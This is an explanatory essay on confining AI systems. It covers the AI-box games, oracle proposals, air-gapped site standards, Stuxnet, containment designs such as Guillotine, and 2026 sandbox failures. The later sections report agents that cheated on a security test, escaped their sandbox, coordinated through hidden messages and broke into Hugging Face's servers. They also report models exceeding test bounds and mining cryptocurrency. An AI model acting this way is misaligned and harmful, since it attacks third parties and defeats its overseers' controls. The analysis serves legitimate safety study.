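In 2002 Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to settle part of the dispute with a game. He offered to play an AI in a private text chat with people who were sure that no AI could talk them into releasing it. They would play the gatekeeper, and he would pay them if he failed. He announced the first two games to the Extropians list that July in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Nathan Russell, who played in March with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean, who played in July with $20 at stake, both let him out.

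The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game, though he reported that he had followed their restrictions on the AI player in both games. The AI player may argue in any way but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and alone decides whether to release the AI. Gatekeepers may resist however they like, by logic, by plain refusal or by dropping out of character. Afterwards the players may reveal only the result, unless both agree to reveal more.

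The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. Getting the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape does not count. This rule makes the AI player's task harder, and it means the game does not test Vinge's argument, in which the keepers follow advice they believe to be harmless. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which a judge would decide whether the gatekeeper had accepted something that would let a real AI escape, and others in which a committee would have to agree to the release.

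He later played three more games for much larger sums. He won one and lost two, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. The AI Alignment Forum page records 26 games by Justin Corwin, who won many but not all of them. Corwin set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage described playing two more games after a victory to find out whether he had won by skill or luck. He chose the opponents who bid the most money and lost to both.

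The games refute fairly well the claim some people make that nobody could ever talk them into opening the box. If another human then persuades such a person in an evening, the claim was wrong. Yudkowsky set out to test this claim, and he played only with people who advocated AI boxes and said they could not imagine being persuaded.

The games are nearly worthless as a measure of how often gatekeepers give in. With three wins in five games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. The gatekeepers were also not a random sample. People who seek out such a game are already interested in AI, and may take an argument about it more seriously than a security guard would. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

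He kept the winning argument secret because he expected readers who saw it to say that it would never have worked on them. He was probably right about many readers, but without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would also apply to a real AI or for one that made sense only in a game. Nor can anyone use the result to train real gatekeepers. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, who had read the rules, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's commitment was.

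The games could understate or overstate the risk at a real site. The AI player was only human, had a few hours rather than years, and could not prepare by studying thousands of earlier conversations. But the gatekeeper was guarding nothing, as the essay *levels of superpersuasion* points out, and the players plainly knew they were talking to Yudkowsky. The essay also observes that real prisoners generally cannot talk their way out, even where security is imperfect. Prisons are much better evidence than the games, because the guards' decisions have consequences and there are a great many guards, but they are evidence only about minds of human ability.

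How far persuasion could go beyond that level is still disputed. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that a powerful AI with many ways of influencing people could get most of them to do something "slightly crazy", such as distrusting a loyal adviser, but probably couldn't make them believe that one plus one is three. If this is right, the danger depends largely on how strange a release would look to the person who has to approve it. Approving one more file transfer in a week of routine transfers would seem much less strange than opening a vault in defiance of every instruction.

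Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that some defenders of confinement would argue for a bigger box "consisting of a sealed lab", or for training the AI with outside exposure and then shutting it in. He thought both proposals were irrelevant if humans could not contain the AI anyway. But a sealed lab changes the problem, since the person who talks to the AI may be unable to release it. His game left this out because it gave one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI.

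### Leakproof worlds and oracles

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what a container with no leaks would be like, rather than whether a mind could break out. He considered creating AI systems inside a virtual world, where they could do as they liked without acting directly on ours. In the ideal case, no information would pass into or out of the simulation.

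Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless, because people must be able to observe the system, and observing it lets out information that affects them. Dan Fabulich had made the point less formally on the Extropians list, where he wrote that an AI with no means of communicating was a "giant space heater" and that its owners might as well turn it off.

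The logic is sound, but it proves only that every useful container leaks something, not whether the leak is dangerous. Lampson was willing to tolerate a small leak. A system that may answer only yes or no to ten questions can give 1,024 different sets of answers, far too few to carry a copy of itself or a persuasive speech. But how much a leak matters depends on what people are prepared to do because of it. The system could still do harm by wrongly answering that a new reactor is safe, if the operators believed it.

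Chalmers also worried about information going into the system. An AI that learns about its makers can use that knowledge to influence them, so he wanted to keep it from learning about the outside world. This precaution exploits the gap in Vinge's argument, because even a very fast mind is poorly placed to escape if it has nothing to study. But an AI that knows nothing about human beings cannot help much with medicine, law or engineering, and a developer who trains a model on human writing has given up the precaution before the system first runs.

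In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined a more practical compromise, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. The AI Alignment Forum page lists the main safeguards that they and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy discussed around that time. These include physical isolation, no control over machinery, limits on what passes in and out, regular memory resets, and a virtual world in which bad intentions might appear first. Another approach is to shape the system's goals so that it has no motive to leave.

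Several of these bear directly on Vinge's prisoner. Regular resets, for example, would prevent it from planning for centuries, but it would still have time to think. Because it thinks a million times faster than its captors, even one minute spent on an answer gives it almost two years.

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and says that people can add many further precautions. If everything else is equal, the comparison is hard to dispute, because an unrestricted system can do everything an oracle can and more. But people who believe an oracle is safe may ask it harder questions, rely on it more, or build it sooner than they would a system that frightened them. Even if an oracle is safer, it might still be dangerous, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves concluded.

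An oracle also raises Good's condition in a practical form, because its keepers would naturally want to ask it how to control a superhuman machine. A wrong answer to that question might do more harm than a wrong answer to any other, and the keepers could not check it by multiplying two numbers, as they could check a factorization.

Confinement is also politically difficult. Fabulich found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for a little more access. Other people may press for that access too. If an oracle's answers cure diseases or make money, patients and shareholders will want more of them, and there will be a reasonable argument for each small extension of its access. An institution will find it harder to keep refusing these people than to train guards to refuse the AI.

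### Holding for long enough

Most defenders of confinement claim only that a box can hold a system of limited ability for long enough to study it, not that it can hold a superintelligence forever. Their opponents accept more of this than the tone of the debate suggests. Brown allowed that a mildly superhuman AI might be usable, and the sceptic in the imaginary dialogue Yudkowsky used to introduce his game accepts that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than people. In remarks in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said limits on a system's capabilities could be useful early in its development, but he did not expect to keep a superintelligent genie "locked up in its bottle forever, or even for a short time".

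The two sides largely agree about systems at the extremes of capability, and the futurist Alexey Turchin later described the boundary between these extremes as a capability threshold. They disagree about how long a system stays between the extremes, whether its keepers can tell when it is about to leave that range, and whether what the keepers learn in the meantime is useful afterwards.

Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In his reply to the 1998 commentators, he still thought a sudden transition more likely than a slow one, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. A transition that took an afternoon would leave the stronger system in a box designed for the weaker one, with no time to improve it, whereas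 over ten years the operators could test each new version, stop if the results alarmed them, and strengthen the site as they went.

Hanson's plan depends on his hope that moral behaviour in small systems would pass to their more powerful descendants. One reason to doubt this is that his method selects for systems that look moral while they are confined and observed. A system that behaves well only because it is being watched would pass as easily as a decent one, but only the decent one would be safe to release. The test is more informative for systems too simple to notice they are being tested, but those least resemble the systems that worry people.

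Even so, confining a system temporarily can produce knowledge that does not depend on the system's good faith. Researchers can learn what it can do, which of its tools cause accidents, and which parts of the container fail first. They can also put Good's question to a system whose answers they can still check, and use what they learn to control the next one. This would meet his condition gradually, without a single leap of trust, as long as each new system remained close enough to the last for people to follow its reasoning.

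## How an air gap works and what still crosses it

Governments have run isolated computer networks for decades, and companies now sell AI systems for use on them, but the debate about confining a superhuman mind referred to very few real sites. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that on 30 June 2026 the software company Palantir introduced a system that lets US government agencies run and train the chipmaker NVIDIA's open models on air-gapped machines. The agencies keep their data and the weights of any model they customise. The same isolation could protect outsiders from a model, but a site built for secrecy checks outgoing material mainly for secrets and may not look for anything harmful that a model has put in it.

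### The parts of an isolated site

An air-gapped site combines separate machines, a ban on outside links, controlled rooms, and rules about what people carry in and out. Thiergart and colleagues specify all four in the SL5 draft, their proposed standard for AI sites.

An air-gapped site can be divided into red zones and black zones. Every machine that can reach protected information has to be in a red zone, and black zones have no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building, so an engineer might walk down a corridor from an ordinary office to a room where no machine connects to an outside network.

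The ban on outside links is complicated by the fact that the network may span several sites. A cable between two cities runs through the outside world, and only encryption keeps its traffic secret. The draft therefore requires two encryption devices in a row at each connection, from different manufacturers, so that a fault in one product does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues list whether even this would be enough against a hostile state as an open question. They do not allow direct network links between weight enclaves at different sites.

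In a red zone, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and pipes and air ducts must not leave gaps in the barrier. The walls muffle speech, and nobody may bring in a camera or a microphone. Computers can leak information through physical emissions, so the draft requires shielding and a separately conditioned power supply. If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the site stores its material.

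The draft grades staff on five levels of sensitivity. People at the highest level may enter a red zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else needs a continuous escort, including a supplier's technician who has come to repair a machine. A private company would do this vetting itself, and its security chief could certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the adversaries they have in mind, and suggest that companies may need government help.

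### A software update goes in

A site could manage without visitors for a while, but its software needs repairs. If staff carry files across the gap by hand, an update might enter a site run on the draft's rules as follows:

1. A supplier writes the update and adds a cryptographic signature. The site trusts the supplier's staff, their tools and the secrecy of their signing key.
2. Staff receive the update on staging machines, which are physically separate from the internal systems. Nobody has checked the update yet, so the site trusts this separation.
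3. Automated detectors screen the update. People review what the detectors flag or cannot decide, either all of it or a sample. The rest can pass without anyone reading it, so the site mostly trusts the detectors.
4. Someone carries the update across the gap. The site trusts the carrier, the disk and the record showing that this is the file that passed the screening.
5. Engineers test the update and sign it again before it may run in a weight enclave, where the AI chips reject any code without a valid signature. The site trusts the testers, the people who hold its signing key and the company that made the chips.

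None of these steps removes the need for trust. A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can sign a harmful update in good faith. Testing helps, but testers can easily miss an unknown flaw. RAND cites an earlier estimate that such a flaw typically stays hidden from outsiders for five years after the first attacker finds it.

Files meant for an AI model are harder to screen than ordinary software because a model can take instructions from text, images or code. A document that contains no working program may still change what the model does. The draft treats such material as malicious code and requires screening for it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. As a partial remedy, staff record which version of the detector screened each item so they can screen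 it again when a better one exists.

The operators could refuse all updates, but then every flaw that outsiders discover would remain in their machines. Isolation makes these flaws harder for an outsider to reach, but not for a model running on the same machines.

### A test result comes out

Suppose staff test whether a model in a weight enclave can find security flaws in software, and managers outside want to know the result. The model produces several thousand pages of work, and a test program scores it. The staff already trust that program to record accurately what the model did.

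The next step is to shrink the result. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results inside the enclave, which saves outbound capacity. A score and a one-page summary also give a model much less room for a hidden message than the full record would. But the people outside then depend on whoever or whatever wrote the summary, and if the model helped write it, they are relying on the system under test to describe its own performance.

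The summary is well within the hardware limit on outgoing data. Monitoring software looks for unusual traffic and concealed content. A researcher on the wider isolated network reads the summary, and someone authorized to release it takes it out of the building.

At that point the managers rely on the site, which relies on its reviewers. One wrong word can do more harm than a large data leak if the page lists the model as having failed the test and the managers release it because of that. A second team that repeated the test with its own tools might catch the error, but more walls would not.

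### One-way links

Some sites use a one-way link, called a data diode, instead of having a person carry data across on a disk. In a common design, the sending end has a light source and the receiving end has only a light sensor, so the receiving side cannot send anything back. No software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. A firewall, by contrast, filters traffic with software, so an attacker who takes control of it can change what it allows through.

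A diode blocks data in one direction but leaves the site exposed in the other. If it points inward, the site can receive updates and questions, and no secrets can leave through the diode, but harmful material can still enter. If it points outward, as it might at a power station that reports its readings to an office, outsiders cannot send commands through it, but any data the site holds can still leak out.

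With a diode, the receiver cannot confirm that a file has arrived or request a missing piece, so the sender has to repeat the data enough to make errors unlikely.

An inward diode would be the safer choice for a dangerous AI, since the model could read questions but could not answer through the link. It would also make the model useless to anyone outside. A site that answers questions needs a path in each direction, and two diodes pointing opposite ways form a two-way channel. They still help, because each path can have its own narrow format and checks. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres combines diodes with strict partitions between parts of the system and mathematically verified rules for passing data between those parts. The safety of the whole system then depends heavily on those rules.

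### Stuxnet and other crossings

The best-known case of attackers reaching an air-gapped site is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where industrial controllers with no internet connection ran thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate one form of uranium from another. The worm reached the controllers and drove centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

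Around the end of 2009, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service, and outside analysts think Stuxnet probably caused many of those removals. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Iran replaced the machines within months, and analysts still disagree about how much time its nuclear programme lost. Press reports attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted making it.

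The attackers could reach the plant without a network connection because people and supplies were already going in. An enrichment plant depends on engineers, contractors, equipment and control software, much of which comes from outside, and the staff had good reasons to let it all in. An air gap keeps strangers off the network, but it is much less effective against something harmful that is hidden in a trusted product or unknowingly brought in by a trusted person.

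The worm's false readings were as serious as its crossing of the air gap. The operators could see that machines were failing, but nothing on their instruments gave them reason to suspect the controllers.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its target to roughly 100,000 computers around the world, which is how researchers found it. It did little damage on most of them because its makers designed it to act only on equipment like that at Natanz. This restriction limited the harm after containment failed, much as Drexler hoped a replicator's dependence on artificial "vitamins" would.

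The American military keeps its networks for secret information apart from the public internet. In 2008, malicious software got into these networks, and the clean-up took more than a year. The Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives and later created a single command for cyber operations. In 2010, the army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning took hundreds of thousands of documents out of the networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Isolating the network did not stop Manning, who had permission to use it. The following year, President Barack Obama ordered agencies that handle secret information to set up programmes against insider threats. The SL5 draft cites this order in its rules on staff.

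These cases prove that air gaps can fail, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, because governments rarely disclose breaches of their secret networks and an attack that an air gap prevented may leave no trace. The cases also suggest that a gap makes an attack from outside expensive. According to RAND, Stuxnet used at least four software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and such flaws sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. Few attackers have that much money and patience. RAND also thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. An air gap is therefore probably necessary against such an opponent, though Natanz shows that it is not sufficient.

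### Containers for advanced AI

Babcock and colleagues considered in 2016 what else a container would need if the opponent were an AI already inside it. They listed six requirements:

- It blocks every input and output that the developers did not intend.
- It keeps the AI from altering log files or the tools that developers use to inspect it.
- It supports automatic checks, called tripwires, that shut the AI down if it behaves abnormally. The AI cannot remove them or study them closely.
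- It can repeat a test exactly, so that developers can investigate strange behaviour.
- It can return the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It keeps separate experiments from communicating with one another.

An air gap helps mainly with the first requirement, and even that is difficult in practice, because developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem and forget to remove it. No software available at the time met all six requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could build a suitable container mostly from existing techniques.

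A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) expanded the list into a research programme in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Every major sandbox and virtual machine product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, so they kept to their earlier advice to layer different kinds of barriers. They also noted that advanced AI runs on many connected computers with graphics processors, while existing tools were mostly made for programs on a single machine, a problem that has grown since.

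They classed putting the data centre in "a very inaccessible place" as heavy containment, a category they expected competing developers to reject as too costly. Cheaper options included using specialised hardware, having outside supervision that managers test with regular drills, and preventing the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers across runs.

Much of the paper concerns the staff. Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so managers can screen and train them carefully, but those few would face whatever trickery it is capable of. An employee might also release it out of conviction. Even if the AI isn't clever, researchers might plausibly switch off a tripwire that keeps giving false alarms, or break a rule that slows their work too much.

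Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge that containment was not a long-term solution. They saw it as a way to test AI systems until developers had made one that understood what people value and did not resist correction. They recognised that an AI needs a great deal of information about people to learn what they value, and that it could use this information to manipulate its keepers. They hoped that a smaller selection might let it learn those values without helping it manipulate people, but did not identify one.

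Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) criticised this line of work in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*. "Stovepiping" means building controls separately, so that they do not share information. One control might detect half of an escape attempt and another the other half, without either detecting enough to raise an alarm. Pittman and colleagues warned that stovepiping would leave parts of the container uncontrolled, through which an AI could escape.

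The criticism is reasonable, but they did not show it happening in an AI container. Their examples are attacks on voice assistants and image classifiers, and a program that tests websites for weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues had already proposed intrusion detection across the layers. The harder problem is that layers protect one another best when they have nothing in common, and a system that connects them all gives them a shared part that can fail. A designer might keep the barriers separate and combine only their alarms, though the alarm system would need especially good protection.

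### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a paper for a workshop on operating systems, gives the most detailed design for isolating a hostile AI in hardware. It proposes a hypervisor, the layer of a computer that runs other systems inside it and controls their access to the hardware. An ordinary hypervisor shares its processor with the programs it supervises, and information can leak between them. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory, with no wiring through which the model could reach the hypervisor's side.

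The supervisor could pause the model, read its memory or cut its power. Every request from the model to a network, disk or graphics processor would have to go through the supervisor, which would log it. The hardware would also prevent the model from adding new program code while it runs. Guillotine machines would identify themselves to any computer they contacted and would reject connections from one another, so that dangerous models could not work together to improve themselves.

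Above the electronics, Mickens and colleagues add physical fail-safes of the kind that engineers use in nuclear power stations. There are six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How operators can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model communicates under supervision | Not applicable |
| Probation | Operators restrict its messages or record more of them | By lifting the restrictions |
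| Severed | The model loses all its channels, but its machines stay on for study | By restoring the channels |
| Offline | The machines lose power, and switches disconnect the cables | By reconnecting them |
| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables | By replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines | They cannot |

Seven administrators control these levels. Any three can make the isolation stricter, but relaxing it takes five. A model would therefore have to win over five administrators to loosen its isolation. It would also need five to block a shutdown, because if it had only four, the other three could still order one. The same rule lets three frightened or dishonest administrators destroy a data centre. Mickens and colleagues accept this bias towards safety, and the administrators can try milder levels first. If the control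 console and the supervisor lose contact, the system goes offline without a vote.

At the standard level, a Guillotine machine is not air-gapped. The model can serve customers and use the internet, and the harsher levels apply only after a person or a program decides that something is wrong. Mickens and colleagues leave the detector for others to supply, but mention several existing methods that could work. This is the weakest part of the design, because a system that behaved well until it had done its damage would never set off the switches. The fail-safes are much more useful against a model that is still trying to get out.

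The paper describes a design but reports no working prototype. Some of the components exist, including hypervisors that engineers have mathematically proved correct and phones that lock their memory against new code. But the scheme needs new processors, and few companies would pay for them voluntarily. Mickens and colleagues want laws that require the most dangerous models to run on such machines, with inspectors who visit the sites and check that the means of destruction still work. Companies that complied would have less legal liability if something went wrong.

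### Security levels against theft

Efforts to prevent the theft of model weights have come closer to producing real facilities. In 2024 RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a site could probably stop. These are separate from the safety levels of the AI company Anthropic, which are modelled on those of biology laboratories. RAND's lowest two levels are meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic criminals. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminal groups and disloyal employees, level 4 most operations by leading intelligence agencies, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

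RAND includes complete network isolation only at level 5, and even there it exempts models in production use because customers have to reach them. Operators would not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault, because they would put security far ahead of convenience.

A site could meet many of these requirements and still follow bad advice from its own model, and most of Guillotine's mechanisms would not help against a thief with a bribed accomplice. But both schemes require several people to approve sensitive actions, so a site that needed both kinds of protection could share some of the expense between them.

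The experts RAND interviewed agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, which others called unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data work and whether a company could adopt them without severely disrupting legitimate use. Such limits are central to the SL5 draft, which still has no specific figure for them.

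RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". It is more hopeful in its 2026 plan for data centres that run finished models, and now recommends that engineers begin detailed design and prototypes. Training new models at that level is harder, because researchers constantly change the code and move large amounts of data.

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft standard, began work in March 2025 under the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its aims go beyond preventing theft. The Foresight Institute's speaker page, *Lisa Thiergart*, lists them as keeping unsafe models from malicious groups and containing "LoC risks", presumably loss of control, to gain time for alignment research. Version 0.1 of the standard covers only the measures that take longest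 to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The US government has also started work on standards. In July 2026, NIST held a workshop on secure AI data centres in response to a national plan that calls for new technical standards for high-security sites. Later that month it published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on the threats to these sites and the gaps in their protection, and invited comments until 25 September. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for the country to move faster, with a national programme to reach the highest security level.

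The chips may take the longest to develop. The SL5 draft requires AI processors that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because part of their protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its supplier to build them well before it knows whether it will need them.

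## What failed in the isolated test environments of 2026

While the SL5 Task Force planned secure sites for 2028 or 2029, AI companies were already testing highly capable agents in sandboxes. Several of these sandboxes failed in 2026, and the agents reached real companies and websites. These failures are the first substantial evidence of how containment works against capable AI. OpenAI has given the most detailed account of one.

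### Cheating on a security test

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a file. Some tasks ran without internet access, and in most settings agents were supposed to work alone. In a longer technical report, OpenAI says it intended the restrictions to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, contact with forbidden destinations, and network activity that staff could not trace.

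OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without several of the safeguards it applies to its public products. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it made containment depend more on the sandbox.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They began to look for the answers elsewhere, and got out of the sandbox through a shared service they were permitted to use. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

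| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first message for other agents, asking for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, one team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They took control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue |
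| 4–5 July | Their heavy use caused an outage | Responders took the service offline and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | They regained internet access and resumed their messages | Staff restarted the security tests |
| 11–13 July | They broke into the systems of Hugging Face | No known response |
| 19 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert started an investigation |
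| 20–21 July | The test stopped | Staff connected the two break-ins, informed Hugging Face and told the public |

The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords, keys, and a limited amount of internal data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also hacked four other services, which it does not name. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack.

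The attack closely resembles a scenario that Babcock and colleagues imagined in 2016, in which a Super Mario player leaves its game only to get a better score. But the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating in other ways, but they had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. Some therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, although OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

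The agents in this case persuaded one another, whereas the AI-box debate had concentrated on whether a confined AI could talk a human keeper into releasing it. One agent doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI concluded that its agents were poor at judging whom to work with, which matters a great deal when a sandbox holds thousands of them.

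### Signs that staff saw and set aside

The agents first reached the internet through the shared service 54 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI later found that the earliest trace was from before then, a file that an agent had written to the service on 20 April.

A team saw some of the behaviour in late May. A month later, responders worked out that agents were passing messages through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff did not think they needed to stop the test. After the outage, responders found that someone or something had gained full control of the service, but the leaders of that response either did not know about the messages or did not understand what they meant.

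OpenAI's experience is a fairly good example of the stovepiping that Pittman and colleagues had warned about, except that the controls that failed to share information were mostly teams of people. The responders in July treated the problem as a break-in at one service. They fixed the known faults, and the tests resumed within two days. They had not asked whether the same agents would try again, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

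The repair also could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when the improvised messages and internet access were available, and the training rewarded some of its cheating. A habit acquired in training is stored in the model's weights, so wiping the machines after each test, as Babcock and colleagues recommended, does not remove it.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. The two companies did not compare their findings until 20 July, when they realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

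OpenAI already had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its monitoring. An earlier alert might not have changed much, because staff had already received several alerts and let the work continue.

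### Boundaries that were broken and boundaries that were never there

In the July incident, the sandbox had a real boundary, and agents got past it partly by exploiting flaws unknown to the software's makers. Other cases that summer sound similar in headlines but had a different cause.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, told OpenAI on 29 July about a failure in one of its test environments. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular had given models a fictional target to attack and told them that they had no internet access. A wrong setting had left the environment connected to the internet, so a model could reach real websites without escaping, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as one of them. While following its instructions to attack the target, a model attacked the real site, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and used passwords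 it found to operate the site.

Meta reported a similar failure in early August. A model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news article on a US congressman's website. Meta said the model had internet access because an independent testing company had misconfigured a setting.

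The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could find their own tools, as a human attacker would, while attacking only a simulated network. Its staff identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. The OpenAI model's actions included opening accounts with outside companies. The test relied largely on the prompt to keep agents within bounds. The prompt named the systems that were in and out of bounds but did not explain how agents could use the open internet, and the institute thought this omission might have contributed to the events. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

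Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House. It considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. In most of these cases, the web connection was deliberate and the model misused it. The browsing tool's limits were the only technical ones Anthropic itself had set.

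A case from China came to light before any of these. Researchers linked to the technology company Alibaba described it in a paper on an agent called ROME. During training, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used the researchers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. A company firewall triggered the alarm.

An incident caused by a wrong setting shows that testers make mistakes, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could have got through a working boundary. A better checklist might prevent similar mistakes. The July incident is stronger evidence of what models can do, because the boundary existed and OpenAI had tested it. Even there, staff made it easier for the agents by giving many tests the same password for the shared service and leaving the tests running after an alert.

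Any large system is likely to have a wrong setting somewhere, and persistent agents are good at finding it. In July, OpenAI wrote about a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. A more persistent model can therefore escape through a fault that earlier models never came across, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

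Nobody can work out a failure rate from these cases, because companies run an enormous number of tests and training tasks and publish the ones that went wrong. OpenAI found many of its own cases only when it searched old records. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report reprinted by KSL.

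### The first pause, and September

OpenAI first stopped the riskiest work, in which its strongest models ran code or used tools that could reach the internet, and then examined each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the stoppage included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the model that had led the attack.

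OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not put a sum of money on them. In its new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI estimated that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to run its models about a sixth less to make room for the monitoring. This is a considerable burden, but much smaller than that of the heavy containment that Babcock and colleagues expected developers to reject.

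The other main change was to the sandboxes. OpenAI ran untrusted code on more strongly isolated virtual machines and added a second, independent layer of network controls. It said it designed these so that a single compromise would not give a model access to the internet.

OpenAI had another containment failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. OpenAI said that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions", Kahn reports. The company halted training of its most advanced models for a second time, and one of its safety leads said that it had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had hardened its systems further.

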